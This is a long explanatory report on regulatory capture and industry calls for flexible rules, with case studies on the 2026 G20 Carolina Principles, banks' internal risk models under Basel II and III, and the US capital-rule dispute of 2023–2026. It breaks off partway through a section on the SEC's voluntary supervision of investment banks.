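# Industry calls for flexible rules and the record of regulatory capture

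## Flexible rules, regulatory capture and how capture is proved

Flexible regulation loosely refers to rules that leave a firm some choice over how, or whether, to meet a public goal. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's own actions repeatedly turn regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's interest. Flexible rules can raise concerns about capture because firms often fill in the details that the law leaves open. Industry groups describe this as a sensible use of knowledge that governments lack, while critics describe it as firms writing their own rules. This argument has gone on for decades in finance and is now taking place in cybersecurity and artificial intelligence (AI).

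Governments recently called for flexible rules. On 2 September 2026 ministers of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and endorsed the G20's *Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), non-binding guidelines that the United States had proposed. The ministers favour applying existing sector rules first and writing new ones only to fill gaps. They back "performance-based and outcome-oriented standards", which let firms reach a regulatory goal by different technical routes, and regulatory sandboxes, supervised trials in which a regulator lifts selected rules. They also want governments to consider what is lost when a technology is adopted late or never. In a separate statement the ministers warned that "outdated or inflexible regulatory approaches can unintentionally restrict innovation." The principles were due to go to the G20's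 leaders at their December summit in Florida, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026).

The day before the endorsement, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reported a White House official's remark that the United States would press G20 members not to set up new AI oversight bodies. Later press coverage described the accord in those terms. The adopted principles contain no such clause and do not mention AI, although the ministers' separate statement does. The nearest provision limits new regulation to matters that existing law cannot adequately address, and a government could create an AI agency without departing from it. Another clause favours updating requirements that no longer suit the technology in use, which could justify either tightening or loosening a rule.

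Technology executives at the meeting, including Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, supported the American position. Huang told reporters that governments should regulate actual rather than hypothetical harm, and that each company must take responsibility for developing the technology safely. The strongest case for flexibility begins with the fact that the people who build a system usually know its weak points before officials do. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that legislatures and agencies cannot gather the scattered, fast-changing information that detailed rules require, and so they fix answers in law before anyone has settled the questions.

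Detailed rules also go out of date. According to Dickinson, American agencies must go through so many procedures to issue or amend a regulation that many avoid doing so, and old rules stay in force while the technology changes (the pacing problem). A regulator and a firm that cooperate can change a practice without reopening the rule. Strict requirements may also hurt small firms more than large ones. Drawing on the economist Sam Peltzman, the Conversable Economist blog's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples: a large company can bear the cost of proving a new drug safe and effective far better than a small innovator can, and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to exit.

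Some of these arguments support conclusions that industry would not like. Dickinson wants courts to apply general law on fraud, contract and injury, with few new technology rules of any kind. He also warns that agencies that give up on formal rulemaking rely instead on guidance documents and informal enforcement, which makes it harder for the public to see what officials do and hold them to account. Some of what is called flexible regulation looks very much like this informal approach.

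### The range of rules

Rules differ in how much they leave to the firm. A restaurant that serves chicken can stand for all of them.

A prescriptive rule specifies the act itself, such as cooking every piece of meat until its centre reaches 75°C. Cooks know what they must do, and an inspector needs only a thermometer to check compliance. But the rule doesn't adapt when methods change, so a chef who holds the meat at a lower temperature for much longer can kill the same bacteria and still break the law.

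An outcome-based (or performance-based) rule sets the required result, such as a maximum amount of salmonella per portion, and leaves the method to the chef. It allows new techniques, but the inspector needs a laboratory and may learn of a failure only when customers fall ill. Such rules work well for harms that are frequent and easy to measure, but poorly for rare disasters, because a careless firm that has been lucky so far has the same record as a careful one.

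A management-based rule requires the restaurant to write its own hazard plan, follow it and keep records. The plan might list each point at which chicken can become unsafe and the control at that point, and include a temperature log. The rule's effect depends heavily on whether the inspector may reject a weak plan. If the inspector can check only that a plan exists and that staff follow it, a restaurant can comply with the law by following a bad plan.

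Under co-regulation, a restaurant association drafts a chicken code, and the food authority approves it and enforces it against every kitchen. The public's main protection is the authority's power to refuse the draft, which does little good if nobody on its staff understands cooking well enough to judge it.

Finally, the restaurant may make a voluntary commitment by putting up a sign in its window that promises to cook chicken safely. No law requires the owner to keep the promise, but customers can stop coming if the owner breaks it, and in some countries a false promise may break the law on misleading advertising.

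Actual regimes mix these types, and a call for "flexible" rules could mean any of them except the prescriptive one. The Carolina Principles support outcome-based standards in one clause and "voluntary, market-driven, and industry-led standards" in another. These differ greatly, because a binding limit on salmonella constrains a restaurant that would rather not comply, while a voluntary standard does not.

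### Theories of capture

People suspected that regulators end up serving the companies they regulate before there was a theory of regulatory capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public demand for supervision while supervising almost nothing, and he expected it to lean further towards the railroads as it aged. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, point out that the letter proves only that one interested observer predicted capture, although scholars have quoted it ever since as proof that the commission was captured.

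The modern theory dates from 1971, when the economist George Stigler published "The Theory of Economic Regulation". Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and shapes it mainly for its own benefit. The state can prohibit, compel, tax and subsidise, so any industry with enough political power will try to use it, above all to keep out new competitors. Stigler's examples included state weight limits for trucks and the licensing of occupations. The article has become the standard reference for regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase in it. An anniversary essay in the online magazine ProMarket lists five core weaknesses in the article, starting with overclaiming.

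Stigler was writing about what this report calls entry-barrier capture, in which established firms obtain strict rules that keep rivals out. Firms can also get rules diluted, delayed or left unenforced, which this report calls weakening capture. Carpenter, a political scientist, and Moss, a historian of economic policy, call it corrosive capture. They believe it has become the more common form, partly because so many health, safety and environmental rules now apply across industries, and a firm gains more from escaping such a rule than from controlling it. The distinction matters for arguments about flexibility because a firm that asks for looser rules may be seeking relief at the public's expense, while one that asks for stricter licensing may be seeking a barrier to rivals. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese observes in *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, an essay in The Regulatory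 Review, that the political left tends to see capture in weak rules and the right in strict ones.

Money and job offers are the obvious means of capture, but two others bear more closely on flexible rules. In 2010 Wendy Wagner, an American law professor, described information capture, in which firms can gain control of a rulemaking by submitting more technical material, not necessarily false, than an agency's staff or any public-interest group can work through. American administrative law encourages this, because a party that wants to challenge a rule in court has good reason to put every possible objection on the record first. A proposal in ProMarket, by co-authors of the legal scholar Eric Posner, lists control of information, the selection of biased experts and the use of money as ways of bending regulation.

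James Kwak, also a legal scholar, calls the other mechanism cultural capture. Regulators who work closely with an industry may come to share its outlook so fully that they think advancing its agenda best serves the public. Nobody pays them, and they may not notice the change. Carpenter and Moss suspect that this mechanism favours deregulation, because firms can all agree on a message of lower costs, whereas a new entry barrier divides them.

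Both mechanisms start from the fact that firms know more than regulators, which is also the basis of the case for flexibility. In a model by the political scientist Nolan McCarty, a regulator who honestly pursues the public interest in a sufficiently complex field still needs information from business, and the resulting policy tilts towards business. McCarty adds that this policy may still be better for the public than a ban or no regulation at all.

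Capture also comes in degrees, and Carpenter and Moss separate weak from strong capture by a simple calculation. Let B be the benefits of a regulation, K its costs, C the loss that capture causes, and η the smallest net benefit (zero or more) at which the regulation is worth having. Without capture, the regulation is worth having if

B − K ≥ η.

Capture is strong if it reverses the verdict, so that

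B − K − C < η.

Suppose a rule brings benefits of 100 at a cost of 60, and η is zero. Capture that destroys 30 of the benefit is weak, because the public still gains 10, while capture that destroys 50 is strong, because the public would be better off without the rule. Stigler's followers often recommended deregulation as the remedy for capture, but that advice suits only strong capture, and even then it is a poor fit if the industry wanted to weaken the rule. In that case it may make more sense to replace the regulator, as the US Department of the Interior did with its offshore drilling agency, the Minerals Management Service, after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill.

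### Testing a claim of capture

Much of the older research inferred capture from results. Stigler recommended this openly: find out who gains from a regulation, and treat the gain as its purpose. The economist Roger Noll saw the flaw. Every regulation moves income from someone to someone else, so a search for winners always succeeds. Carpenter and Moss propose a stricter standard. Anyone who claims capture should

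- offer a defeasible account of the public interest, meaning one that evidence or argument could overturn;
- show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's; and
- show that the industry acted deliberately to bring about the shift, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Each part is difficult. People disagree about the public interest, so Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests using statutes as one benchmark. If an agency departs from what the legislature enacted, and industry pressure explains the departure, the claim of capture has a firm basis. But industry may have shaped the statute as well, and the benchmark gives little help where no statute exists, as is often the case with a new technology.

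Showing that policy has shifted toward industry requires a baseline. Coglianese imagines an industry that persuades its regulator to weaken a planned standard, cutting the cost of compliance from tens of billions of dollars to billions. The industry has won compared with the original plan, but it still pays billions that it would not pay without the rule. The public may have lost nothing if the original plan would have imposed costs far out of proportion to its benefits.

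Most claims of regulatory capture fail because they don't establish causation. Influence is the difference between what a regulator did and what it would have done if nobody had lobbied, and no one can observe what it would have done. Lobbying disclosures, the legally required reports of who spent what on which issues, record the lobbying but not its effect on the regulator.

A firm getting what it wanted from a regulator proves very little by itself. The public may have wanted the same thing, or officials may have made a mistake, let policy drift, or acted for other reasons that happened to suit the firm. In 1927, for example, the US Federal Radio Commission refused to expand the broadcast spectrum, which limited the room for new stations to compete with existing ones, and later writers treated the refusal as a textbook case of capture. Moss and Jonathan Decker re-examined the episode and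 found that every major interest group, from listeners to equipment manufacturers, had supported the commission because the decision kept costs down and protected the quality of existing broadcasts. They found no sign of improper pressure from broadcasters. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, judge the evidence of capture in this case to be "essentially zero".

An industry's silence about a rule is no more proof of capture than its success is. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large firms stopped asking for changes to the federal limit on cotton dust in the workplace once they had paid to comply with it, and inferred that they now valued the rule as a barrier to new competitors. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, broad public support or the many obstacles to changing American laws would have kept the rule just as stable.

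On present evidence, the Carolina Principles would not meet the test for regulatory capture. Executives had a motive and publicly took the administration's side, but the principles are not binding, so it is hard to identify any rule that has changed. The Star's report gives no evidence that a company wrote or altered a clause, and the text does not include the demand against new AI bodies. This assessment would change if evidence showed that companies helped draft the principles and national rules then drew on them.

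Carpenter and Moss concede that the standard may miss real capture. Firms hold most of the records that would show intent, and cultural capture may leave no records at all. Carpenter and Moss still apply the same standard to cultural capture, asking whether firms deliberately set out to change the regulators' outlook for their own gain. In their view, the closest thing to a proven American case is the Civil Aeronautics Board, the now abolished agency that controlled entry to the US airline market. Even there, they find proof of the industry's intent and action "elusive". A claim of capture that fails the test may therefore still be true. "Suspected" is the fair word where critics can show motive and benefit but not cause.

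### What happens when nobody enforces

A voluntary programme can fail without being captured, so whether flexible rules work is a separate question from whether anyone has captured them. Firms choose whether to join, so a participant's good record may reflect the kind of firm that signs up rather than the programme's effect. Researchers need to compare participants with firms outside the programme.

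Andrew King and Michael Lenox made such a comparison for Responsible Care, the environmental and safety programme that the American chemical industry's trade association set up after the 1984 gas disaster at Bhopal in India. Members promised to follow codes of good practice, but during the study period the programme had no explicit sanctions for those who fell short. In a 2000 article, King and Lenox used the toxic releases that US plants must report to the government to track members and non-members from 1987 to 1996. Members improved more slowly than non-members, and the study found no evidence that joining had sped up a firm's improvement. Because firms joined by choice, the two groups may have differed in ways the comparison missed, but the results give little support to the idea that peer pressure alone made the programme effective. King and Lenox concluded that industries find it hard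 to sustain effective self-regulation without explicit sanctions.

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel asked in 2010 when a promise of self-policing leads to better conduct. They followed US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to keep their promises when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. Both results make sense if a firm that signs up under threat mostly wants to remove the threat, while a firm that signs up freely has some motive of its own, which regular inspection helps to sustain. Facilities with poor compliance records, where regulators had most reason to want a change, were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can add to ordinary enforcement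 but cannot replace it.

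## Banks' own risk models in capital rules, from Basel II to today

Since the late 1990s, banks in many countries have been able, with their supervisors' permission, to use their own risk models to calculate how much capital the law requires them to hold. The large American investment banks used similar models under a separate programme from 2004. Supervisors write the formula and set the level of safety, and the bank supplies numbers for the formula. Researchers have compared those numbers with later defaults and with other banks' numbers for the same borrower, which provides unusually good evidence of how a flexible rule worked.

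A bank's capital is roughly the money its shareholders have put in plus the profits it has kept. Capital absorbs losses first, so a bank that funds €100 of loans with €8 of capital and €92 of deposits and other debt can lose €8 before its depositors and lenders are at risk. Banks usually prefer to hold less capital than regulators want. In *The Next Steps on Capital*, a speech he gave as the chief bank regulator at the Federal Reserve (the US central bank), Barr (2024) explained that capital costs a bank more than debt does, partly because deposit insurance and other government support make debt cheap. Higher requirements can therefore raise the price of loans.

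### Basel I and its fixed weights

In 1988 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors, agreed on the first international minimum for bank capital, now known as Basel I. Banks had to hold capital of at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets. Each type of asset had a fixed weight: 0% for loans to the governments of rich countries, 20% for loans to their banks, 50% for home mortgages and 100% for loans to companies. A €100 million company loan therefore needed €8 million of capital, and €100 million of mortgages needed €4 million.

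Supervisors could check this prescriptive rule with simple arithmetic, but it required as much capital for a loan to the safest multinational as for a loan to a company close to bankruptcy. Because safe loans earn little interest, banks had reason to sell them and keep the risky ones.

Banks also found ways to cut the capital requirement without cutting the risk. A bank could sell €100 million of consumer loans to a separate company, which paid for them by issuing bonds, and promise to cover the first €3 million of losses. If the loans normally lost €1 million, the bank still bore almost all the likely losses, but under American rules it needed at most €3 million of capital instead of €8 million. Basel I also required no capital for promises to lend that ran for less than a year, so banks made promises that lasted 364 days. David Jones, an economist at the Federal Reserve, listed such methods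 in 2000 and called them regulatory capital arbitrage.

The case for flexibility had merit, because the rule had fallen behind the market within about a decade and large banks already graded their borrowers far more finely than its four weights allowed. But the banks' skill at getting round the fixed weights was also a reason to doubt that they would report their own estimates neutrally.

### How banks obtained the use of their models

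Capital rules first allowed banks to use their own models for trading risk. In 1993 the Basel Committee proposed a standard calculation for the risk that bonds, shares and currencies in a bank's trading portfolio would fall in price. Large banks and their international association, the Institute of International Finance (IIF), objected that it was cruder than the models their traders already used. The Committee gave way, and its 1996 amendment let approved banks base their capital requirement for this risk on their own models.

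In 1998 the IIF then asked for the same treatment of loans, urging supervisors to recognise banks' models of credit risk, the risk that borrowers fail to repay. Some of these models estimated losses on a whole loan portfolio, allowing for borrowers defaulting together. The Committee reviewed the models in 1999 and declined to recognise them, because banks had too few years of default data and supervisors had no reliable way to check the results.

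Basel II, published as *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (2004), was a compromise. Supervisors kept control of the formula, including its assumption about how much borrowers tend to default together, but banks could supply some of the inputs. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) describes this "internal ratings-based" approach as allowing banks, subject to conditions, to use "their own internal measures for key drivers of credit risk". In the foundation version, a bank estimated only how likely each corporate borrower was to default, while in the advanced version it estimated the other inputs too. Banks without approval used a standardised approach, with fixed weights that often depended on credit ratings from outside agencies.

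The Basel Committee expected capital requirements to fall and limited how fast they could. Under the Basel II text, the requirement for a bank on the foundation approach could not fall below 95% of the Basel I amount in the first year. The floor for all banks using their own models was 90% in the second year and 80% in the third.

### The internal-ratings formula

The formula needs four numbers for each loan:

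- the probability of default (PD), the chance that the borrower defaults within a year;
- the loss given default (LGD), the share of the loan that the bank loses if the borrower defaults;
- the exposure at default (EAD), the amount the borrower would owe at that point; and
- the effective maturity (M), roughly the number of years the loan has left to run.

For a loan to a large company, the capital required per euro of exposure is

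K = [LGD × N((G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) ÷ √(1 − R)) − PD × LGD] × A.

N is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a point on the bell curve into a probability, and G is its inverse. The expression inside N raises the borrower's ordinary default probability to the level it would reach in a very bad year, one so bad that only one year in a thousand is worse. R measures how strongly the borrower's fate depends on the general economy. Supervisors set it at

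R = 0.24 − 0.12 × (1 − e^(−50 × PD)),

so it lies between 0.12 and 0.24 and is higher for safer companies. Multiplying the bad-year default probability by LGD gives the bad-year loss. The formula then subtracts PD × LGD, the loss the bank should expect in an average year, because banks are supposed to cover that from loan pricing and provisions.

The last term, A, adjusts for maturity, since a long loan has more time to go wrong:

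A = (1 + (M − 2.5) × b) ÷ (1 − 1.5 × b), where b = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)².

The capital for the loan is K × EAD, and its risk weight is 12.5 × K, because 12.5 × 8% = 100%.

The table shows the calculation for a €100 million loan with an LGD of 45% and a maturity of 2.5 years, using two estimates of the default probability.

| Step | PD of 1% | PD of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on the economy (R) | 0.193 | 0.213 |
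| Default probability in the bad year | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| Loss in the bad year | €6.3 million | €4.4 million |
| Less expected loss | €0.45 million | €0.23 million |
| Maturity adjustment (A) | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| Capital | €7.4 million | €5.6 million |
| Risk weight | 92% | 70% |

Halving the default estimate cuts the capital by a quarter. On €50 billion of such loans, the bank would save about €900 million. LGD matters even more, because K rises and falls in exact proportion to it: at a PD of 1%, lowering LGD from 45% to 30% would reduce the capital from €7.4 million to €4.9 million. (Basel II also multiplied the total by 1.06, a factor that the Committee later dropped.)

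A supervisor would struggle to tell which default estimate is right. Suppose a bank has 200 such borrowers with a true default rate of 1% a year, or two defaults in an average year. Even if the defaults were independent, the bank would see one or none in about four years out of ten. The supervisor can therefore learn little from a single good year, and several good years in a row may only reflect a strong economy.

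### What researchers found in the banks' numbers

Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied German loans in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, a 2016 European Central Bank working paper. German banks moved their loan portfolios to the model-based approach in stages, so the researchers could compare loans under the banks' own risk estimates with loans that were still under fixed risk weights at the time. Actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage point higher than the banks had estimated. Loans made under the model-based approach had lower risk weights than loans under fixed weights, but they defaulted more often and lost more money.

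The study covers years of financial crisis, when defaults exceed any long-run average, so the gap between estimated and actual defaults is not enough to show that banks deliberately understated risk. The interest rates are stronger evidence. Banks charged higher rates on the loans to which their models assigned low risk weights, which suggests that their loan officers knew about the risk. The reform also favoured large banks, which could afford to build models. Their capital requirements fell, and they expanded lending at the expense of smaller banks. A flexible rule can thus give established firms an advantage similar to that from entry-barrier capture.

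In a 2014 paper, Matthew Plosser and João Santos, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared banks' risk estimates for American syndicated loans, which several banks make together to one borrower. Comparing estimates for the same borrower removed the effect of the economy. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk. Average default estimates could differ by as much as one percentage point between banks, enough to improve the capital ratio on a typical loan portfolio by up to a third. The low-capital banks' estimates also explained the loans' interest rates less well. Honest differences in method could explain why banks' estimates differ, but they don't so easily explain why the banks with less capital tended to report lower risk.

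Trading models show the same pattern. A bank with an approved model reports each day's value at risk, the loss it expects to exceed on one trading day in a hundred, or two or three days a year. Its capital requirement is a multiple of that figure. The multiple is 3 if losses exceeded the estimate on four days or fewer in the past year, and it rises with each further day to reach 4 at ten. A low estimate therefore saves capital now, and the penalty comes later, if at all. In *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (2017), Taylor Begley, Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Kuncheng Zheng found that when a bank's capital fell, its losses exceeded its reported estimates significantly more often in the next quarter. This happened most when the whole financial system was under stress. They also used the steps in the penalty scale, which change how much a bank gains by under-reporting, to support the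 conclusion that banks under-reported partly to save capital.

The Basel Committee's own review in 2013 was milder. It compared risk weights at more than 100 banks and asked 32 of them to assess the same borrowers. Up to three-quarters of the variation in average risk weights came from real differences in what the banks held. The 32 banks mostly agreed on how to rank borrowers by risk, but differed over how risky the borrowers were overall. For most of these banks, replacing their estimates with the typical one would have moved a capital ratio of 10% by less than one percentage point. For the outliers, it would have moved the ratio by up to two points in either direction. The study suggests that the average model was not wildly wrong, but it could not detect optimism that all banks shared, because it measured each bank against the others.

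### Did the industry capture the Basel Committee?

*Transnational Regulatory Capture?* (2012), by the political scientist Kevin Young, tested critics' long-standing claim that large banks wrote Basel II for themselves. It examined how the financial industry lobbied the Committee during the negotiations. Industry groups had close and frequent access to the Committee, but Young found that this access did not reliably lead to influence and that their lobbying was much less effective than other scholars had supposed.

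The record of the negotiations fits this finding. The IIF asked for full recognition of portfolio models and did not get it. In 2003 the industry did get expected losses subtracted from the formula, which lowered requirements. The German government, which feared for the country's many family firms, played a large part in another concession, a lower requirement for loans to small and medium-sized companies. Banks benefited from this too, but the government was acting for small borrowers.

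Ranjit Lall, also a political scientist, argued the opposite in the same year. He said that large international banks benefited from arriving first and shaped the agenda before smaller banks and the public knew about it. Young's evidence only partly rebuts this, since lobbyists who lose many arguments over details may already have won on the basic approach.

Under the standard that Carpenter and Moss set for a claim of capture, the evidence on Basel II clearly shows industry action but only partly shows a harmful shift in policy. Because the Committee had a good public reason to replace Basel I, capture of the decision to use models is suspected but not shown. The under-reporting that researchers found is good evidence that banks gamed the rule once they had it, but firms can game a rule without having influenced it.

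### Basel III and the 72.5% floor

After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, the Committee's Basel III reforms raised the amount and quality of capital that banks must hold. The last part, agreed in 2017, restricted banks' use of their own models. Banks could no longer use the advanced approach for loans to large companies and other banks, and had to apply minimum values to the inputs they could still estimate. The Committee also abolished models for operational risk, the risk of losses from fraud, cyberattacks and failed processes.

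The broadest limit is the output floor. A bank that uses its own models must also calculate its risk-weighted assets with the standardised approach, and the total it uses may not fall below 72.5% of the standardised total. If the €100 million loan above were the bank's only asset and had a standardised weight of 100%, the bank would need at least €5.8 million of capital. A default estimate of 0.5% gives slightly less than that, so the bank would gain nothing from a lower estimate.

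The floor brings back some of the weakness of Basel I. It may be the binding limit for a bank with very safe assets, and an additional safe loan may then need as much capital as a somewhat riskier one. The Committee accepted this drawback because it no longer trusted models enough to rely on them alone.

### The American dispute, 2023–2026

American regulators went further than the Committee. On 27 July 2023, a few months after Silicon Valley Bank and two other large lenders failed, they proposed new rules for banks with at least $100 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposed rules to strengthen capital requirements* (2023) put the average increase in required common equity tier 1 capital, the strictest measure, which consists mostly of shareholders' money, at 16%. Most of the banks already had enough capital to meet the new requirements. According to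 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2023), which supervises national banks, the proposal would have ended the use of internal models for both credit and operational risk. RegReport's *Banking agencies propose stricter capital requirements, seek comments by Nov. 30* (2023) recorded votes of 4–2 at the Federal Reserve and 3–2 at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits.

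The industry's campaign was unusually public. American Banker's *Banks' fight against capital rules reaches Sunday Night Football* described a television commercial, shown during a game with nearly 20 million viewers, that blamed the proposed rules for higher prices. Center Forward, a non-profit that need not disclose its donors, made the commercial. Goldman Sachs bought newspaper advertisements, and the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, ran a campaign with the slogan "Stop Basel Endgame". Shaw (2023), in *Bank Allies in Congress Join Fight Against New Capital Rules*, reported that dozens of members of Congress also opposed the proposal, many with substantial campaign funding from banks.

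Some of the industry's objections had substance. Six trade associations wrote to the agencies in September 2023 that the proposal relied on data the public could not see and so, in their view, broke the federal law on rulemaking, according to SIFMA's *Banking Trade Associations Call on Banking Agencies to Re-Propose Basel Rule* (2023). The Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest American banks, later compared the American increase in capital requirements with estimates of 5.6% for the EU and less than 1% for Britain. These percentages depend on how strict each jurisdiction's rules already were, so they do not show which would end up with the highest requirements.

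In October 2023 Barr vigorously defended the proposal to the American Bankers Association, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Basel Endgame Rules* (2024). Eleven months later he announced "broad and material changes". The increase for the eight largest banks would be 9% instead of the 19% first proposed. Banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets would be exempt from almost all the new requirements but would have to count unrealised gains and losses on their securities. Barr attributed the changes to public comments and better data. Schroeder's Reuters report, *Fed's Barr unveils sweeping bank capital plan changes after pushback, delays*, emphasised intense opposition from Wall Street and threats of litigation.

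Both accounts may be right. The 2023 proposal had set the risk weights on mortgages above the international standard, and Barr's revision brought them back to it, so that change is hard to call a retreat from Basel III. Other changes, such as a longer period before banks' trading models had to pass certain tests, gave banks more flexibility than the original proposal.

The agencies never published Barr's revised version for comment. After the change of administration in January 2025, Michelle Bowman, who had voted against the 2023 proposal, took over as the Federal Reserve's head of supervision. The agencies issued a new package on 19 March 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) would abolish the model-based "advanced approaches", so the largest banks would calculate credit and operational risk by a single standardised method. By then,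 American banks gained little from the models because they also had to meet a standardised requirement, which was the binding one for most of the largest banks, according to Jones Day's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul Of Capital Framework Part I* (2026). The 2026 package also proposed the lower requirements that the industry had campaigned for.

Trading is the exception, because banks would keep their models there. The international accord uses the standardised result as a floor for the models, while the American proposal drops the floor and makes the standardised result a ceiling. If the standardised method gave a requirement of 100 for a trading business, a bank whose model gave 50 would hold 50, and a bank whose model gave 130 would hold 100. Given the evidence about under-reporting in trading models, this is the weakest part of the package.

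Estimates of the overall effect differ mainly because they include different things. The table shows the average change in common equity tier 1 requirements reported in National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*.

| Part of the package | Largest banks |
|---|---|
| Basel III rules | +1.4% |
| Surcharge on the eight most important banks | −3.8% |
| Both together | −2.4% |
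| Both, with planned changes to stress tests | −4.8% |

Banks with less than $100 billion in assets would get a 7.8% cut. Barr, still on the Federal Reserve's board, cast its only vote against the package. Barr (2026), in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr*, counted more than 20 places where the package falls materially below the international standard. He put the total reduction for the biggest banks at $60 billion, including an earlier loosening of a separate limit on borrowing, and warned of an international "race to the bottom". In a June 2026 speech that the BIS republished, he said that American requirements were already near the low end of academic estimates of the best level. Kress (2026), in *Courting Crisis*, a post written with the editors of the blog Money and Banking, also argued that the proposals would substantially weaken the rules for the largest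 banks.

Bowman's defence relies partly on the pacing problem. The Federal Reserve fixed the coefficients for the surcharge on the biggest banks in 2015 and promised to review them regularly. Bowman (2026), in *Capital Rules for the Real Economy*, pointed out that it had still not completed a review more than ten years later. Surcharges had risen even for banks that had grown only as fast as the economy. Barr accepted this point in 2024 and planned an update himself, but he objects to the way the 2026 proposal makes the change, because it also moves the American measure towards a less strict international one. Bowman also argued that excessive requirements push lending out of banks and into less regulated firms, and that requirements would stay above 2019 levels.

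Some regulators also criticize fixed formulas. The FDIC's chairman, Travis Hill, voted for the package but doubted that any complex standard formula can measure operational risk accurately.

The American episode is the closest in this history to a demonstration of capture that weakens rules. The industry's motive and effort are public, and the proposed change in capital requirements went from a 16% increase to a cut. But an election, a new head of supervision and some reasonable technical criticism also preceded the outcome, and nobody can say what the agencies would have done without the campaign. The 2023 proposal was also only a draft, and a poor measure of the public interest where it exceeded the international standard. The case for capture would be stronger if records showed that the agencies took particular clauses from the industry's submissions without doing their own analysis.

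On 30 September 2026 the Federal Reserve finalized part of the package, voting 6–1 to change its stress tests, annual exercises in which it estimates each large bank's losses in an imagined recession (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). It will ask for comments on its models and scenarios every year and average test results over two years. Outsiders can now find errors in the regulator's models, but banks can also see in advance which assets the test treats leniently. The capital rules were still not final on 1 December, when Bowman testified that she expected the Federal Reserve to finish them shortly but gave no date (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*).

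### The European Union and Britain

The EU and Britain have kept both the models and the floor, but neither applies the floor in full yet. In the EU, most of the final Basel III rules took effect on 1 January 2025, with the floor at 50%. It rose to 55% in 2026 and is due to reach 72.5% in 2030. In June 2025 the European Commission postponed the new rules on trading risk to January 2027, largely because other countries, above all the United States, had not yet adopted theirs.

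The EU also softened the floor for loans to companies without a credit rating, which are common in Europe. Until the end of 2032, a bank may count such a loan at 65% instead of 100% in the standardised calculation if it estimates the company's default probability at 0.5% or less. The €100 million loan in the example would qualify with an estimate of 0.5% but not 1%. The concession protects firms that never needed a rating from a sudden rise in borrowing costs, but it also makes the floor depend partly on the estimates it was meant to check.

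Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, postponed its start date three times. The last time, in January 2025, it cited uncertainty about American plans and chose 1 January 2027. The floor is to start at 60% and reach 72.5% in 2030. The authority later proposed delaying the new rules for banks' own trading models until 2028. There is a respectable reason for these delays, since a country that moves first may put its banks at a disadvantage abroad. But this also means that a campaign against the rules in one country can slow them down in others without any lobbying there.

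## The SEC's voluntary supervision of investment banks, 2004–2008

In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, set up the Consolidated Supervised Entities programme, under which the large American investment banks used their own risk models. Unlike a bank under Basel II, an investment bank could choose whether to join and could later leave. Five firms that had no other group supervisor joined: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley. By the end of September 2008, none survived in its old form, and the SEC had closed the programme.

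### Why the firms wanted a supervisor

The SEC had long regulated broker-dealers, companies that buy and sell securities for customers and for themselves. A large investment bank had a parent, or holding company, that owned one or more broker-dealers and many other businesses around the world. The Federal Reserve supervised the holding companies of commercial banks, but no American agency could impose similar supervision on the big investment banks.

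A 2002 EU directive on financial conglomerates made this gap a problem for the firms. It required groups that did business in the EU to be supervised as a whole, and foreign groups had to show that their home regulator provided equivalent supervision. A group that could not show this might have to hold extra capital or put its European businesses under a separate holding company. The firms took this concern to the SEC, which proposed a programme in October 2003 and adopted it the following year.

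The investment banks also wanted lower capital requirements. The SEC wrote in its final rule, *Alternative Net Capital Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2004), that the new calculation "responds to the firms' requests" to bring capital requirements closer to their own risk management.

### What each side got

The SEC's net capital rule is meant to ensure that a failing broker-dealer can pay its customers. To calculate its net capital, a firm starts with its equity, adds certain long-term debts that rank behind its other debts, and subtracts assets it could not sell quickly. The result is its tentative net capital. The firm then subtracts a "haircut" for each security it owns, to allow for a fall in price, which leaves its net capital. For most firms that hold customer accounts, net capital must be at least 2% of an amount roughly equal to what customers owe the firm.

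The programme replaced the SEC's fixed haircuts with each firm's own estimate of its possible losses. For market risk, the firm used a multiple of its value at risk, as banks did for trading. The table shows the effect on a hypothetical broker-dealer whose customers owe it $50 billion.

| Billions of dollars | Fixed haircuts | Own models |
|---|---|---|
| Equity and qualifying debt | 10 | 10 |
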